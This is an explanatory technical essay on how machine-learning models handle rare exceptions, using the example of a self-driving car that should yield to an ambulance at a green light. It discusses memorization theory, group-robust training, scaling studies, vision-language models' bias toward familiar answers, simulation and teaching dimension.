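Sagawa and colleagues also tried a much stronger penalty on large weights, which kept the network from fitting every training example. Average accuracy on new bird pictures was still 95.7%, but the network now classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training pictures correctly, and 21.3% of its new ones. As in the opening arithmetic, a network that can't fit every example can keep average error low by fitting the smallest group poorly.

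### When accuracy requires fitting rare examples

Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) gives the strongest counterargument to the premise that training for average accuracy neglects exceptions. Feldman proves that when data are long-tailed, a learner that ignores examples that appear only once cannot reach the best possible average accuracy.

He defines memorization by comparing training with and without an example. For a training algorithm A, a dataset S and its i-th example, with input x_i and label y_i,

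$$\text{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i].$$

Here h is a trained model, and the second term refers to models trained without example i. The value is close to 1 if models almost always get the example right when trained with it and almost never when trained without it.

In Feldman's basic model, the data consist of N kinds of case. The learner knows roughly how frequencies are distributed but not which kind has which frequency. Suppose one kind appears once in n samples. It may be a freak that will hardly ever return, or it may be one of the many kinds with a frequency of around 1/n, which together matter a good deal. A single appearance doesn't reveal which. The best the learner can do is work with the expected frequency of a kind that has appeared once,

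$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]},$$

where α is a frequency drawn at random from the possible ones. The factor α(1−α)ⁿ⁻¹ gives more weight to frequencies at which a single appearance is likely, and the extra α in the numerator is the chance that the next case is of the same kind. The theorem, in its simplest form, is

$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{best possible error} + \tau_1 \times (\text{expected number of once-seen examples that the model gets wrong}).$$

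Feldman calculates the excess error from ignoring once-seen examples for a Zipf distribution with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 samples. About 17% of the samples are the only ones of their kind, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. With ten equally common classes, a learner that only guesses on these samples gets 90% of them wrong, so its excess error is 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or about 7 percentage points. The best possible error in this setting is about 15%, so ignoring these samples raises the error by almost half.

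The size of this penalty depends on how heavy the tail is. In the invented fleet from the earlier Good-Turing example, kinds logged exactly once make up about 0.16% of future cases. Failing to fit them could lower accuracy by at most 0.16 percentage points, although they might include most of the dangerous cases.

Feldman's result conflicts with the opening arithmetic because his basic model assumes that a learner can memorize the right answer for one kind of case without changing its answer for any other. But a rare exception resembles common cases in which a different response is right, so fitting it can easily make the learner get some of those wrong.

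If the theorem applies to real networks, a network can learn a whole subpopulation from one training example. This requires what Feldman calls coupling, meaning that a model's answer on one member of a subpopulation is correlated with its answers on the others. Coupling is plausible for methods that copy the label of the most similar stored example. Feldman also shows that it holds for linear classifiers in many dimensions if the subpopulations are different enough, and he considers it likely for deep networks. Coupling was evidently imperfect in the Waterbirds experiment, since the network fitted every training picture in its worst group but still got 40% of new pictures from that group wrong.

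Wrong labels weaken the case for memorizing. Feldman's theorem still applies when some labels are wrong, as long as the label on an example seen only once is the one most likely to be right, but ignoring the example does less harm to accuracy as that likelihood falls. Li and colleagues add that memorizing can be harmful when many labels are wrong; a network that memorizes a mislabelled ambulance clip, for example, learns to keep driving when it should yield.

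Memorizing can also mean keeping details that don't matter. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021) prove in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* that for some tasks, any nearly optimal learner must retain almost all the information in many of the examples it saw only once. The learner can't tell which details are relevant, so it can't safely discard any. In the car's case, those details might include the junction and the weather as well as the siren.

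The theorem concerns an example that was in the data when the model was trained. It does not show that a single weight update on a finished model would work as well.

### Do real networks learn this way?

Measuring memorization directly would require retraining a network many times without each example in turn, which would take millions of training runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, giving each a random 70% of the photographs. For each photograph, they compared the networks that had trained on it with those that had not.

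About 32% of the photographs had a memorization value of at least 0.3. Removing them from the training data reduced accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random reduced it by 2.6. The most heavily memorized photographs were a mixture of unusual and mislabelled ones, as the theory predicts.

Feldman and Zhang then looked for single training pictures that helped the model classify particular test pictures correctly. They counted a pair if the training picture had a memorization value of at least 0.25 and raised the chance of a right answer on a test picture of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 pairs, which included 1,462 different test pictures. For 1,298 of these test pictures, about 2.6% of the test set, only one training picture had an effect that large.

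This is good evidence that what a network learns from one example can carry over to new ones. But a gain of 15 points is far from a reliable correction. The two pictures in a pair also usually looked alike, so while some training pictures may have taught the network about an unusual kind of object, others may have helped only with near-copies.

*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a network memorizes less. The researchers gave each training picture an extra label chosen at random and trained an added layer to predict it from the network's internal features. Random labels follow no pattern, so the layer can succeed only if those features identify individual pictures. On ImageNet, it reached about 70% accuracy. The researchers then penalized the rest of the network whenever the layer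 succeeded. The penalty raised accuracy on new ImageNet pictures by 1.5 points, to 68.5%. But on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, even a mild penalty reduced accuracy on new pictures.

They suspect that memorization helps when the training data contain too few examples of some kinds of picture. The two experiments are hard to compare, because they also used different types of network. The ImageNet result counts against any general rule that more memorization makes a network more accurate. It doesn't directly contradict Feldman and Zhang, though, because being able to identify a picture is different from needing to train on it to label it correctly.

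If a network can combine what it has memorized, an example it saw only once may help well beyond that example's own subpopulation. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) prove this in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* for a linear model, which adds up a contribution from each input feature. Under their conditions, the model can learn the contributions of most rare features, including many that appear only once, and then handle combinations of them that never occurred in training.

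Another experiment trained neural networks to add up the values of three images. Most images were handwritten digits, but the training data also contained ten unfamiliar written characters, each with its own value and each shown exactly once. Each test input contained two of these characters. When the network fitted the training data almost perfectly, its test loss was 0.18. With a strong penalty on large weights, its training loss was still only 0.02, but its test loss was 2.87.

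The network in this comparison processed each image separately and then added the results. Another version, which mixed the three images from its first layer on, had a test loss of 23 even when it fitted the training data almost perfectly. Whether the network could combine memorized pieces therefore depended on its design. The test also reused the same ten character images, so it showed that the network could recombine what it had memorized, but not that it would recognize the same character in different handwriting. For the car, this would be like recognizing the one siren in its training data at a new junction, which is useful but doesn't mean it would recognize other sirens.

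### Changing what training counts

The most direct remedy for neglect is to make rare errors count for more. In reweighting, the developer multiplies the loss on each example by a weight, usually larger for rarer groups. In the opening example, any weight above 2 on the exception makes the change worthwhile. The disadvantage is that a larger weight also allows more needless stops. With a weight of 20, training could add up to 20 needless stops for each exception that the car handled correctly.

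Oversampling has a similar effect, but it shows the network rare examples more often instead of changing the loss. Sagawa and colleagues drew equally from the four groups in Waterbirds, so the network saw each of the 56 pictures of waterbirds on land about 21 times as often as it otherwise would have. This gives the group more influence without adding new information about it.

Logit adjustment changes the network's scores, or logits, to compensate for how common each label is. In a simple version, the developer subtracts the logarithm of each label's frequency from its score after training. Suppose "pull over" is the right label in one scene in 10,000, and the network gives it a probability of 1% in a particular scene and "drive on" 99%. Subtracting the logarithms amounts to dividing each probability by the label's frequency, which gives 100 for "pull over" and about 1 for "drive on", so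 the car pulls over. If the network's probabilities are accurate, 99 out of 100 such stops will be needless. A smaller adjustment can reduce the number of needless stops. But if the network gives the ambulance scene the same scores as an ordinary green light, no adjustment can make the car respond to them differently. Adjusting by label also does little about a shortcut, because it raises the score for "waterbird" equally on every background.

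Group DRO, which Koh and colleagues tried on WILDS, is a form of group-robust training. In the version that Sagawa and colleagues studied, it minimizes the average loss of the worst-performing group,

$$\max_{g}\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(Z_i, \theta),$$

where n_g is the number of training examples in group g. During training, the program gives more weight to groups whose loss is high, which adds less than 5% to the running time. Fixed weights can't always achieve the same result. Sagawa and colleagues constructed a two-example problem in which the lowest possible worst-case loss is 0.6, but minimizing the weighted loss gives 1.0 whatever the weights.

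They compared three methods, choosing the best settings for each on held-out data. The reweighting here was done by sampling equally from each group:

| Task | Standard: average / worst group | Reweighting: average / worst group | Group DRO: average / worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 / 63.7 | 95.1 / 88.0 | 93.5 / 91.4 |
| Hair colour | 94.9 / 47.8 | 92.9 / 83.3 | 92.9 / 88.9 |
| Sentence pairs | 82.8 / 66.4 | 81.2 / 64.8 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

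Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by 11 to 41 percentage points and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Reweighting did nearly as well on the pictures, but on the sentence pairs its worst-group and average accuracy were both lower than with standard training. The network seems to have fitted the rare group of sentence pairs at the expense of the others.

These gains depended on stopping the network from fitting its training data perfectly. Once the loss on every example is close to zero, multiplying it by a weight changes almost nothing. Group DRO scored 41.1% on the worst hair-colour group with the usual settings, the same as standard training, and 86.7% with a stronger penalty on large network weights.

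This seems to contradict Feldman's theorem and the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, in which perfect fitting helped. A plausible explanation is that the 56 waterbirds on land share the shape of the bird, and a network that can't store them one by one has to use that shape if their errors count heavily enough. The ten written characters each appeared once and had an arbitrary value, so they had no common pattern to learn, and the penalty only made the network lose what it had stored. If that is right, limiting memorization should help with exceptions that have dozens of varied examples and hurt with those that have only one.

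The rare groups in these experiments were also not very rare. Waterbirds on land made up 1.2% of the training pictures, and the smallest groups in the other two tasks made up just under 1%. Liu and Feng give one in a million as a possible share for critical driving events. If one of four groups were that rare, sampling the groups equally would show the network each critical scene 250,000 times as often as it naturally occurs, with a serious risk that the network would fit the details of those few recordings.

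Group DRO needs a group label on every training example, and the researchers who defined the groups in these experiments already knew what the shortcut was. Developers can likewise label examples of ambulances at green lights, but not examples of an exception that nobody has noticed.

Even when the group is known and labelled, the gain can disappear if the group's make-up changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) proposes a method for this problem and compares it with earlier ones after changing the make-up of the minority group, for example by altering the mix of bird species in Waterbirds. Most of the earlier methods lost accuracy on their worst group. One of them, PDE, slightly outscored the new method on the original data, but its performance fell by about 34.7% after the change.

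## Whether larger models and more data remove the problem

Most of the remedies for neglect described so far work only on exceptions that somebody has noticed and labelled. Training a larger model on much more data might make this noticing and labelling unnecessary. On the optimistic view, training data drawn from a large part of the web already includes most of the situations that would be unfamiliar to a driving network, such as ambulances at junctions. The model can reason step by step about situations that are still unfamiliar, and developers can simulate scenes that hardly ever occur on real roads.

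On the opposing view, more data help, but each further step into the tail requires disproportionately more data. The earlier example had 10,000 kinds of traffic situation under a Zipf distribution. If a network needs 100 examples of a kind to handle it, it needs about 98,000 cases in total to handle the 100th most common kind, about 980,000 for the 1,000th, and about 9.8 million for the 10,000th. Kinds 101 to 1,000 and kinds 1,001 to 10,000 each make up 23.5% of all cases, so handling the second group adds as much coverage as handling the first but takes ten times as much data.

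This calculation assumes that a network learns nothing about one kind of situation from examples of the others, which the optimists dispute. Researchers have tested this assumption by counting how often something occurs in a model's training data and checking how well the model handles it.

### Accuracy and frequency in the training data

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues measured how a model's accuracy on factual questions varies with the number of relevant documents in its training text. For a question about Dante's birthplace, they counted the documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when around ten documents were relevant and more than 55% when around 10,000 were. That is a gain of roughly ten percentage points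 for every tenfold increase in documents.

Questions about obscure facts do not seem to be harder in themselves, since people who had the background text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Its accuracy fell sharply on the questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both versions did badly on questions with few, so the experiment is good evidence that relevant documents improve accuracy but provides little information about the rarest facts.

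The researchers then estimated how large a model would have to be to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Their introduction gives one quadrillion weights, but their later analysis gives more than a quintillion, over five million times the size of the largest BLOOM model. Extrapolating that far produces a weak forecast, particularly since it assumes the training method stays the same. In 2022, they also tested a remedy that didn't require a larger model. When they gave a model a paragraph containing the answer, it no longer did worse on rare facts. Even a simple search program that fetched three paragraphs from Wikipedia improved accuracy, most of all on rare facts.

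Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, found a similar relation for pictures. They listed 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets and counted how many training examples had each concept in both the picture and its caption. They compared these counts with the performance of 34 models, some of which matched pictures with text while others generated pictures. Performance rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the count:

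$$\text{performance} \approx a + b \log_{10}(\text{number of examples}).$$

Each tenfold increase in examples of a concept adds the same b points. If a developer collects ten times as much data from the same sources, the counts of rare and common concepts both grow tenfold, so both gain b points. The gap between them doesn't narrow until the common concept approaches 100%.

The relation still held after the researchers removed the 50 million training pictures most similar to the test pictures, and it also held for models trained only on artificial pictures and captions.

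Collecting data from a different source may not fill the gaps either. Udandarao and colleagues found that concepts rare in one web dataset were usually rare in the others, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.97, and Kandpal and colleagues found the same for facts. A model also learns less from a picture of a rare thing if the caption doesn't mention it. In one of the datasets, 36% of pictures shared no listed concept with their captions.

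The study's best evidence that scaling could solve the problem comes from a test of 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. All 40 models scored lower on these than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points. Among the larger models, though, each extra point on ImageNet went with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap narrowed as models improved.

A wormsnake is rare, but it isn't necessarily an exception to a pattern the model has learned. The model may simply have learned too little about it. At a green light with an ambulance behind, a driving network has a strong tendency to go, and examples of ordinary green lights reinforce it. Frequency studies therefore test the effect of having few examples, but not the effect of a strong tendency toward the wrong answer.

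### Rare versions of common tasks

The other half is easier to see when a task closely resembles a more common one. McCoy, Yao and colleagues argued in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) that language models trained to predict the next word would do better when the right answer was likely text, even on tasks where likelihood should make no difference. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% of the time when it was an unlikely one. For decoding a simple cipher, the figures were 51% and 13%.

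GPT-4 also did better on common tasks than on rare variants of them. It could multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it made a mistake when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. It decoded a message written in a cipher that is popular on the web, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. When the same message used a shift of 12 places, GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", a fluent sentence that had almost nothing to do with the message.

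A year later, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. The model did almost as well on rare tasks as on common ones. For instance, it formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9% accuracy. This strongly supports the claim that reasoning can handle unusual cases.

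But the researchers suspected that the tasks had become too easy to reveal a difference. When they made sorting harder by choosing words that all began with the letter i, the gap reappeared, and o1-preview did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. On the ciphers, its accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. The model dates from September 2024, so these scores are out of date, but making a test harder is still a useful way to check whether a gap has really disappeared.

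### Familiar pictures with one detail changed

The most direct test of an exception alters a familiar problem so that the usual answer becomes wrong. In a well-known riddle, a surgeon cannot operate on a boy because the boy is the surgeon's son, and the solution is that the surgeon is his mother. If a reworded version states that the surgeon is the boy's father, a model that still answers "the mother" has given the solution to the original riddle.

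Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, did the same with pictures. They added a leg to birds and mammals, a stripe to the Adidas logo, and a row or column to game boards, and asked five leading models of the time to count. The set also included altered flags, chess positions, optical illusions and grids with one odd cell. The models answered every question about the unaltered familiar subjects correctly. On the test pictures they averaged 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers matched the usual but wrong one. The 17% overstates how well they did, because it includes yes-or-no questions about illusions, on which guessing gets half right. The average over the six counting tasks was 11.4%.

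Poor counting doesn't fully explain these scores. When the researchers asked questions such as whether an animal with an extra leg was "an animal with 4 legs", across all the subjects, the models were right 25% of the time, well below chance. The extra leg also registered in the part of such models that processes pictures. A simple classifier using only that part's output got the leg count right about 95% of the time. Removing the background raised the average counting score to 38%, which suggests that a familiar setting encourages the familiar answer.

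Vo and colleagues found that models from two families did worse as they got larger, because they followed the usual pattern more often. This counts against the view that larger models will remove the problem, though later evidence on size is more favourable to it.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. It used 554 pairs of pictures, each showing a normal subject and a copy with an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears, and people checked every pair. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2025 in a related way, using missing parts, altered logos and brain scans as well as counting.

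| Test | Who answered | Correct on normal pictures (%) | Correct on altered pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues | Five models of 2025, average | 100 | 17.1 |
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-5 | 78.3 | 46.7 |
| Sun and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7 | 46.6 |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | 16 models, average | 91.6 | 49.5 |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 47.5 |
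| Alzahrani and colleagues | People | 98.9 | 97.5 |

The rows come from tests with different pictures and questions, so the difference between 17% and 50% does not measure progress. Sun and colleagues also mentioned the usual fact before asking, which makes a model more likely to give the usual answer. Alzahrani and colleagues offered four possible answers, but this made little difference, since the average on altered pictures was 46.8% without them.

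The score for people in the last row is also a little high, because it comes from a majority vote of 25 people on each picture, which removes individual slips, while each model answered alone. In the study by Vo and colleagues, people working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%. Still, voting is unlikely to account for most of the 48-point gap, and in 77% of their errors on CounterCount's altered pictures, the models gave the usual count.

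Larger models did better in most of the families that Alzahrani and colleagues tested, but the best model named in their main results, Gemma-4-31B, scored only 64.6% on altered pictures. The models wrongly gave the usual count in about two thirds of cases when a part was missing, compared with 22% to 36% when the picture had extra parts. If the same holds on the road, a self-driving car may have more trouble with a traffic light that has gone dark than with an extra sign.

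Reasoning helped much less with altered pictures than it had with rare tasks. Alzahrani and colleagues had switched it off for their main comparison, and when they switched it on in four models, accuracy rose by an average of 3.8 points. Vo and colleagues found that longer reasoning raised accuracy to about 40% and then lowered it. The cipher tasks state the unusual rule in the question, so a reasoning model can work from it. But a model shown a photograph of a five-legged dog isn't told that anything is unusual, and it may never start to check. OpenAI's o3, for example, answered 36% of the questions without any reasoning.

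However, the models in CounterCount averaged only 53.8% even when a sentence warned them that some pictures were altered. Sun and colleagues gave models an enlarged view of the altered part, which helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 but had little effect on several open models or made them worse.

Making the subject look less familiar can work better. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) flipped each picture in four groups from the test by Vo and colleagues, and asked models to report legs, for example, as "ITEMs". Together, the two changes improved accuracy for all 14 models tested. The models evidently had some ability to count that the familiar presentation kept them from using.

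### How far these results apply to the newest models

None of these studies tested the strongest models of autumn 2026, and some developers report much better results. In *Seed 2.0 Official Launch*, ByteDance claims that its own model achieves "industry-leading scores" on the test by Vo and colleagues. The test pictures are public, so a model may have trained on some of them or on similar ones. In that case, retraining would have fixed a known exception, which is different from the model handling one it has never seen.

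In a small informal test, *Testing Gemini 3 Pro*, Batra (2025) drew a cat with six legs, a shoe with two stripes, a flag with seven stripes and a board with five pieces, and Gemini 3 Pro counted all four correctly. But the drawings were crude and lacked the realistic backgrounds that seem to encourage the usual answer, and the cat picture included the words "Count carefully!"

Four successes also leave a great deal of room for failure. If a model fails on a share p of such pictures, the chance that it gets n independent ones right is

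$$(1-p)^n.$$

A model that failed on half of all altered pictures would pass a test of four, by getting them all right, about once in 16 tries. The chance of passing such a test stays above 5% until the failure rate reaches about 53%.

Guessing "four" is reasonable when a photograph is unclear, because almost every dog outside such tests has four legs. But the tests show that the models rely on the usual answer even when the picture is clear enough for people to see that the answer is wrong. A driving network that relied on the usual answer in the same way would drive on at the green light even if its microphones and cameras had registered the ambulance, so better sensors would not correct the mistake.

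These models were answering questions about pictures, though, while a car has video, sound and several seconds to gather evidence. Developers also train driving systems on driving, so we can't infer from the size of the gap in these tests how often a car will make a similar mistake.

### Simulating what the road does not supply

Unlike people who write trivia tests, developers of self-driving cars can stage rare cases. They can do this with a world model, which here means a network trained on recordings to generate what a car's sensors would register next, given what the car does. Engineers can use one to put an ambulance behind the car at a green light and vary the weather, traffic and distance. Waymo's world model is intended for generating rare scenes like this. Engineers can test the car on these scenes or add them to its training data without waiting for the real event or endangering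 anyone.

A generator also learns from data, so its output may drift towards what is common. When Vo and colleagues were making their test, they asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings in its logo, and it often drew the normal four. Udandarao and colleagues asked three older picture generators for rare concepts and got many incorrect pictures, including some of a bird called the chuck-will's-widow. A driving generator with the same fault might be asked for an ambulance on the wrong side of the road and show it on the correct side. If nobody checked the result, the car would train on another ordinary scene labelled as an unusual one.

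CounterCount shows that the problem is manageable for a set of 554 pairs. It used a newer generator to make pictures as odd as a giraffe with five heads, checking each one and generating it again if it was wrong. Checking millions of driving scenes by hand would be far more expensive, and the checker would have to judge both whether the picture looked right and whether the other cars moved as if real people were driving them.

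Feng and colleagues introduced dense reinforcement learning in 2023 to reduce the computation needed for long stretches of simulation in which nothing happens. The method applies the idea behind the curse of rarity by training only on the critical moments and discarding the rest. They used it to train the simulated traffic around a car to produce dangerous encounters more often, so that the car's faults would show up sooner.

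The method depends on a definition of "critical". If critical means close to a collision, the simulator will produce cars that cut in and brake hard, but it won't search for a driverless car that blocks an ambulance while keeping a safe distance from everything. Engineers can add blocked ambulances to the definition once they have thought of them. Simulation can therefore easily produce many examples of a known exception, but it is less useful for discovering one that nobody has put into the simulator or its measure of danger.

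### Models that put the scene into words

A vision-language-action model is trained on pictures and text, like the models discussed above, but it also controls a vehicle. Given camera images, it may first produce a description such as "an ambulance is approaching from behind" and then a path for the car. Its appeal over a network trained only on driving recordings is that it can use knowledge from web text, which often explains what drivers should do about ambulances, even if few recordings show it. People can also instruct the car in words.

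The description can be wrong in the same way as the leg counts. If the scene looks like an ordinary green light, the model may describe it as one, and any reasoning that follows will start from a false premise. Even when the description is correct, the path may not match it, because the description and the steering are separate outputs that training has to link.

Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (2025) provides 4,021 recorded segments, each about eleven seconds long, for measuring how such systems handle rare scenes. Waymo selected situations that it says occur less than 0.03% of the time. If that is a share of driving time, the collection's 12 hours correspond to at least 40,000 hours of ordinary driving, which helps explain why outside researchers could not easily gather such a set themselves.

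Many of these scenes allow more than one acceptable response. A car might slow down behind a cyclist or pass with plenty of room, and a test that measured how closely the car matched the recorded driver would penalize one of these choices. Waymo therefore had people rate possible ways of driving through each scene and based its Rater Feedback Score on their ratings, which is a better way to test how systems handle exceptions.

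The test is open-loop, meaning the system proposes a path but the recording continues regardless. If the system reacts two seconds late, the recording doesn't show the consequences, such as an ambulance that has already stopped behind the car. The score measures whether the first decision was sensible, but a developer would still need simulation or road tests to learn whether the car gets through the whole situation.

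Of the collection's 4,021 segments, 2,037 are for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for the final test. *HERMES* (2026), a driving system that uses vision-language models, adds its own annotations of rare situations to the training and validation segments. This is a sensible way to build a better driver, but a high score would then partly reflect how well a system learns rare situations that Waymo has already found and collected. It would be weaker evidence of how the system handles situations missing from the collection, where developers most need broad pretraining to work.

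### Fewer failures, or failures that are harder to find

Larger models and more data have clearly reduced the number of failures. They have probably also reduced failures on things that are merely rare, since the larger models in the study by Udandarao and colleagues improved most on the rarest concepts. The evidence that they help is weaker for exceptions that look like something common. The 16 models tested in CounterCount, released in 2025 and 2026, gave the usual wrong answer on altered pictures about two times in five on average. However, they didn't include the strongest models available, and they answered with reasoning switched off.

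When a system does score 100%, it is hard to tell whether it now handles every exception or the test omits the ones it still fails on. By the formula used above for Batra's four drawings, if p is small, a run of n successes rules out a failure rate above roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. To show that a car fails on fewer than one scene in 100,000, a developer therefore needs about 300,000 scenes without a failure, drawn from the same mix that the car will meet. A few thousand hand-picked scenes can reveal a fault but can't establish a rate that low.

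Improving a model can make its remaining failures harder to study, because each kind occurs less often. Suppose a fleet of self-driving vehicles makes 10,000 trips a day, and a better model reduces failures on exceptions from one trip in 1,000 to one in 100,000. The fleet then goes from ten failures a day to one every ten days. If those failures are spread evenly over 100 kinds of situation, each kind recurs only about once in 1,000 days, so engineers may have a single recording of it to learn from for nearly three years.

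## What one example leaves undecided

The third premise of the case for retraining is that one example does not determine how widely a correction should apply. If engineers label the ambulance clip "pull over", that label doesn't settle whether the car should also pull over for a tow truck with amber lights, a fire engine with its siren off, or an ambulance on the far side of a divided road. Traffic codes cover these cases, though their rules sometimes differ. Feldman's theorem gives a reason to fit a clip like this one, but not a way to decide how broadly to apply its label. A larger network can't get this information from the clip either, because the clip doesn't contain it.

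In a simplified case, ten yes-or-no features describe every scene, and all ten are present in the ambulance clip: a siren, flashing lights, a large vehicle, white paint, an approach from behind, the same side of the road, a junction, a green light, rain and darkness. The only rules allowed have the form "if these features are present, yield". Each feature is either in the rule or not, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules, and all of them fit the clip, from the one that requires all ten features to "always yield", which requires none.

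In a second, very different exception, a small, dark, unmarked police car comes towards the car on a dry country road at noon, with its siren on but no flashing lights, and the car should again yield. This scene shares only the siren with the ambulance clip. Any rule that requires one of the other nine features would have let the car drive on, so only "yield if there is a siren" and "always yield" remain. One ordinary scene without a siren, where the car should drive on, eliminates "always yield" and leaves only "yield if there is a siren".

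The count was so favorable because the list was short and was assumed to contain the right rule. If the list contained every possible way of sorting the 1,024 combinations of features into "yield" and "drive on", it would have 2¹⁰²⁴ rules. The ambulance clip would eliminate half of them. Half of the remaining rules would classify any other combination as "yield" and half as "drive on", so somebody would have to label all 1,024 combinations to identify the right rule.

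The count also depends on the features being known already. "Yield if there is a siren" still stops the car for an ambulance on the far side of a divided road, and no labelled scene can correct that while the ten features don't include a barrier. If "no barrier in between" were added as an eleventh feature, and the ordinary scene also had no barrier, the same three scenes would leave two rules, one requiring only a siren and the other requiring a siren and no barrier.

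A developer has plenty of ordinary scenes in the archive, but these can only show that a rule is too wide. Suppose the archive contains siren-free scenes with every combination of the other nine features, and the driver rightly drove on in all of them. These scenes eliminate the 512 rules that don't mention the siren. The other 512 remain, including "yield if there is a siren at a junction in the rain after dark", because under all of them the driver drives on when there is no siren. Only another exception can show that a rule is too narrow, and the developer lacks one when exceptions are rare.

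### Choosing the examples

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, asked how few examples are enough if a teacher knows the rule and picks the scenes. For each rule c in a list C, take the smallest set of labelled examples that fits c and no other rule on the list. The teaching dimension is the size of the largest of these sets:

$$\text{td}(C) = \max_{c \in C}\; \min_{\tau \in T(c)} |\tau|,$$

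where T(c) contains all the sets of examples that single out c. The examples have to work for any learner whose answers agree with them. This condition prevents the teacher and learner from agreeing on a secret code in which, say, the third scene in the archive stands for the third rule.

For a rule that applies whenever certain features are all present, the number of examples needed is min(r + 1, n), where n is the total number of features and r is the number the rule requires. "Yield if there is a siren" has r = 1, so the police car on the country road and the same scene with its siren off are enough. The ambulance clip does not help here, because on its own it eliminates none of the 1,024 rules. A rule that requires a siren, an approach from behind and the same side of the road needs four examples.

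In the proof, Goldman and Kearns start from a scene that has only the features the rule requires, then remove these one at a time. Each resulting scene is a near miss, Patrick Winston's 1970 term for a negative example very similar to a positive one. Winston's program learned concepts such as an arch made of toy blocks. A recitation from MIT OpenCourseWare explains the idea with lamps. If every lamp in the program's examples is blue, the program accepts blue but does not require it. If it is then given a red object that is labelled as not a lamp but otherwise matches its model, it can make blue a requirement, because only colour could explain the change of label.

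Near misses are much more informative than ordinary scenes. If the ambulance scene recurs with the siren off and the car should drive on, that scene eliminates 512 of the 1,024 rules. An ordinary scene with only three of the ten features eliminates eight. A system can also look for near misses itself. ALIGN, the program in *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses*, retrieves them from its own stored examples. It outperformed a version of the method without near misses on hand-drawn sketches and maps from a strategy game. A driverless-car developer could similarly search its archive for scenes that match the ambulance clip except for the siren.

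Random examples do worse than chosen ones because they often repeat the same irrelevant details. Suppose each of the nine irrelevant features appears in half of all siren scenes, independently of the others. The chance that one random siren scene lacks all nine, as the police-car scene does, is 1 in 512. Engineers would need eight more random siren scenes for a 95% chance that each irrelevant feature is missing from at least one of them. Features that usually occur together are harder to separate. If 90% of sirens come with flashing lights, engineers would need 29 random siren scenes for a 95% chance of seeing one without them.

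Zhu (2012), in *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners*, makes the same comparison for a rule with a cut-off, such as the distance at which a siren starts to matter. The error is about 1/n after n random examples, and about 1/2ⁿ if the learner chooses the examples. Reducing the error to 1% would take about 100 random examples or seven that the learner chose. A teacher who knows the cut-off needs two examples, one on each side of it.

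Even an ideal teacher can need many examples. Goldman and Kearns describe a list of rules that is very simple but very hard to teach, and a similar list could arise in driving. Suppose a learner thinks the rule is either "yield to every siren" or "yield to every siren except at one particular junction", which could be any of 5,000. To teach the rule with no exemption, the teacher has to give an example from each of the 5,000 junctions, because each example eliminates only one alternative. If the learner already knew that exactly one junction was exempt, a single example from that junction would be enough. The number of examples needed therefore depends heavily on which rules the learner considers possible.

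A teacher also needs more examples for rules with an order of priority, such as "if an officer waves you on, go; otherwise, if there is a siren, yield; otherwise, if the light is green, go". Goldman and Kearns show that a simple kind of ordered list over ten features takes between 10 and 19 examples. Up to ten of these show the correct response to each feature on its own, and the rest show which feature takes priority when two conflict.

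The passenger in the car is not a teacher in this sense, because nobody chose the ambulance scene for what it would teach, and the passenger can't add a second example with an unmarked police car. Engineers with a simulator can stage both scenes, but only if they have already worked out the scope of the rule they want the car to learn.

Assumptions about the learner can reduce the number of examples further. *On a Combinatorial Problem Arising in Machine Teaching* (2024) lists several later models of teaching, including one based on the learner's preferences among rules. For instance, a learner that always picks the narrowest rule that fits the examples would choose "yield if there is a siren" after seeing the ambulance and the police car, without needing the ordinary scene.

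### Why people often manage with one

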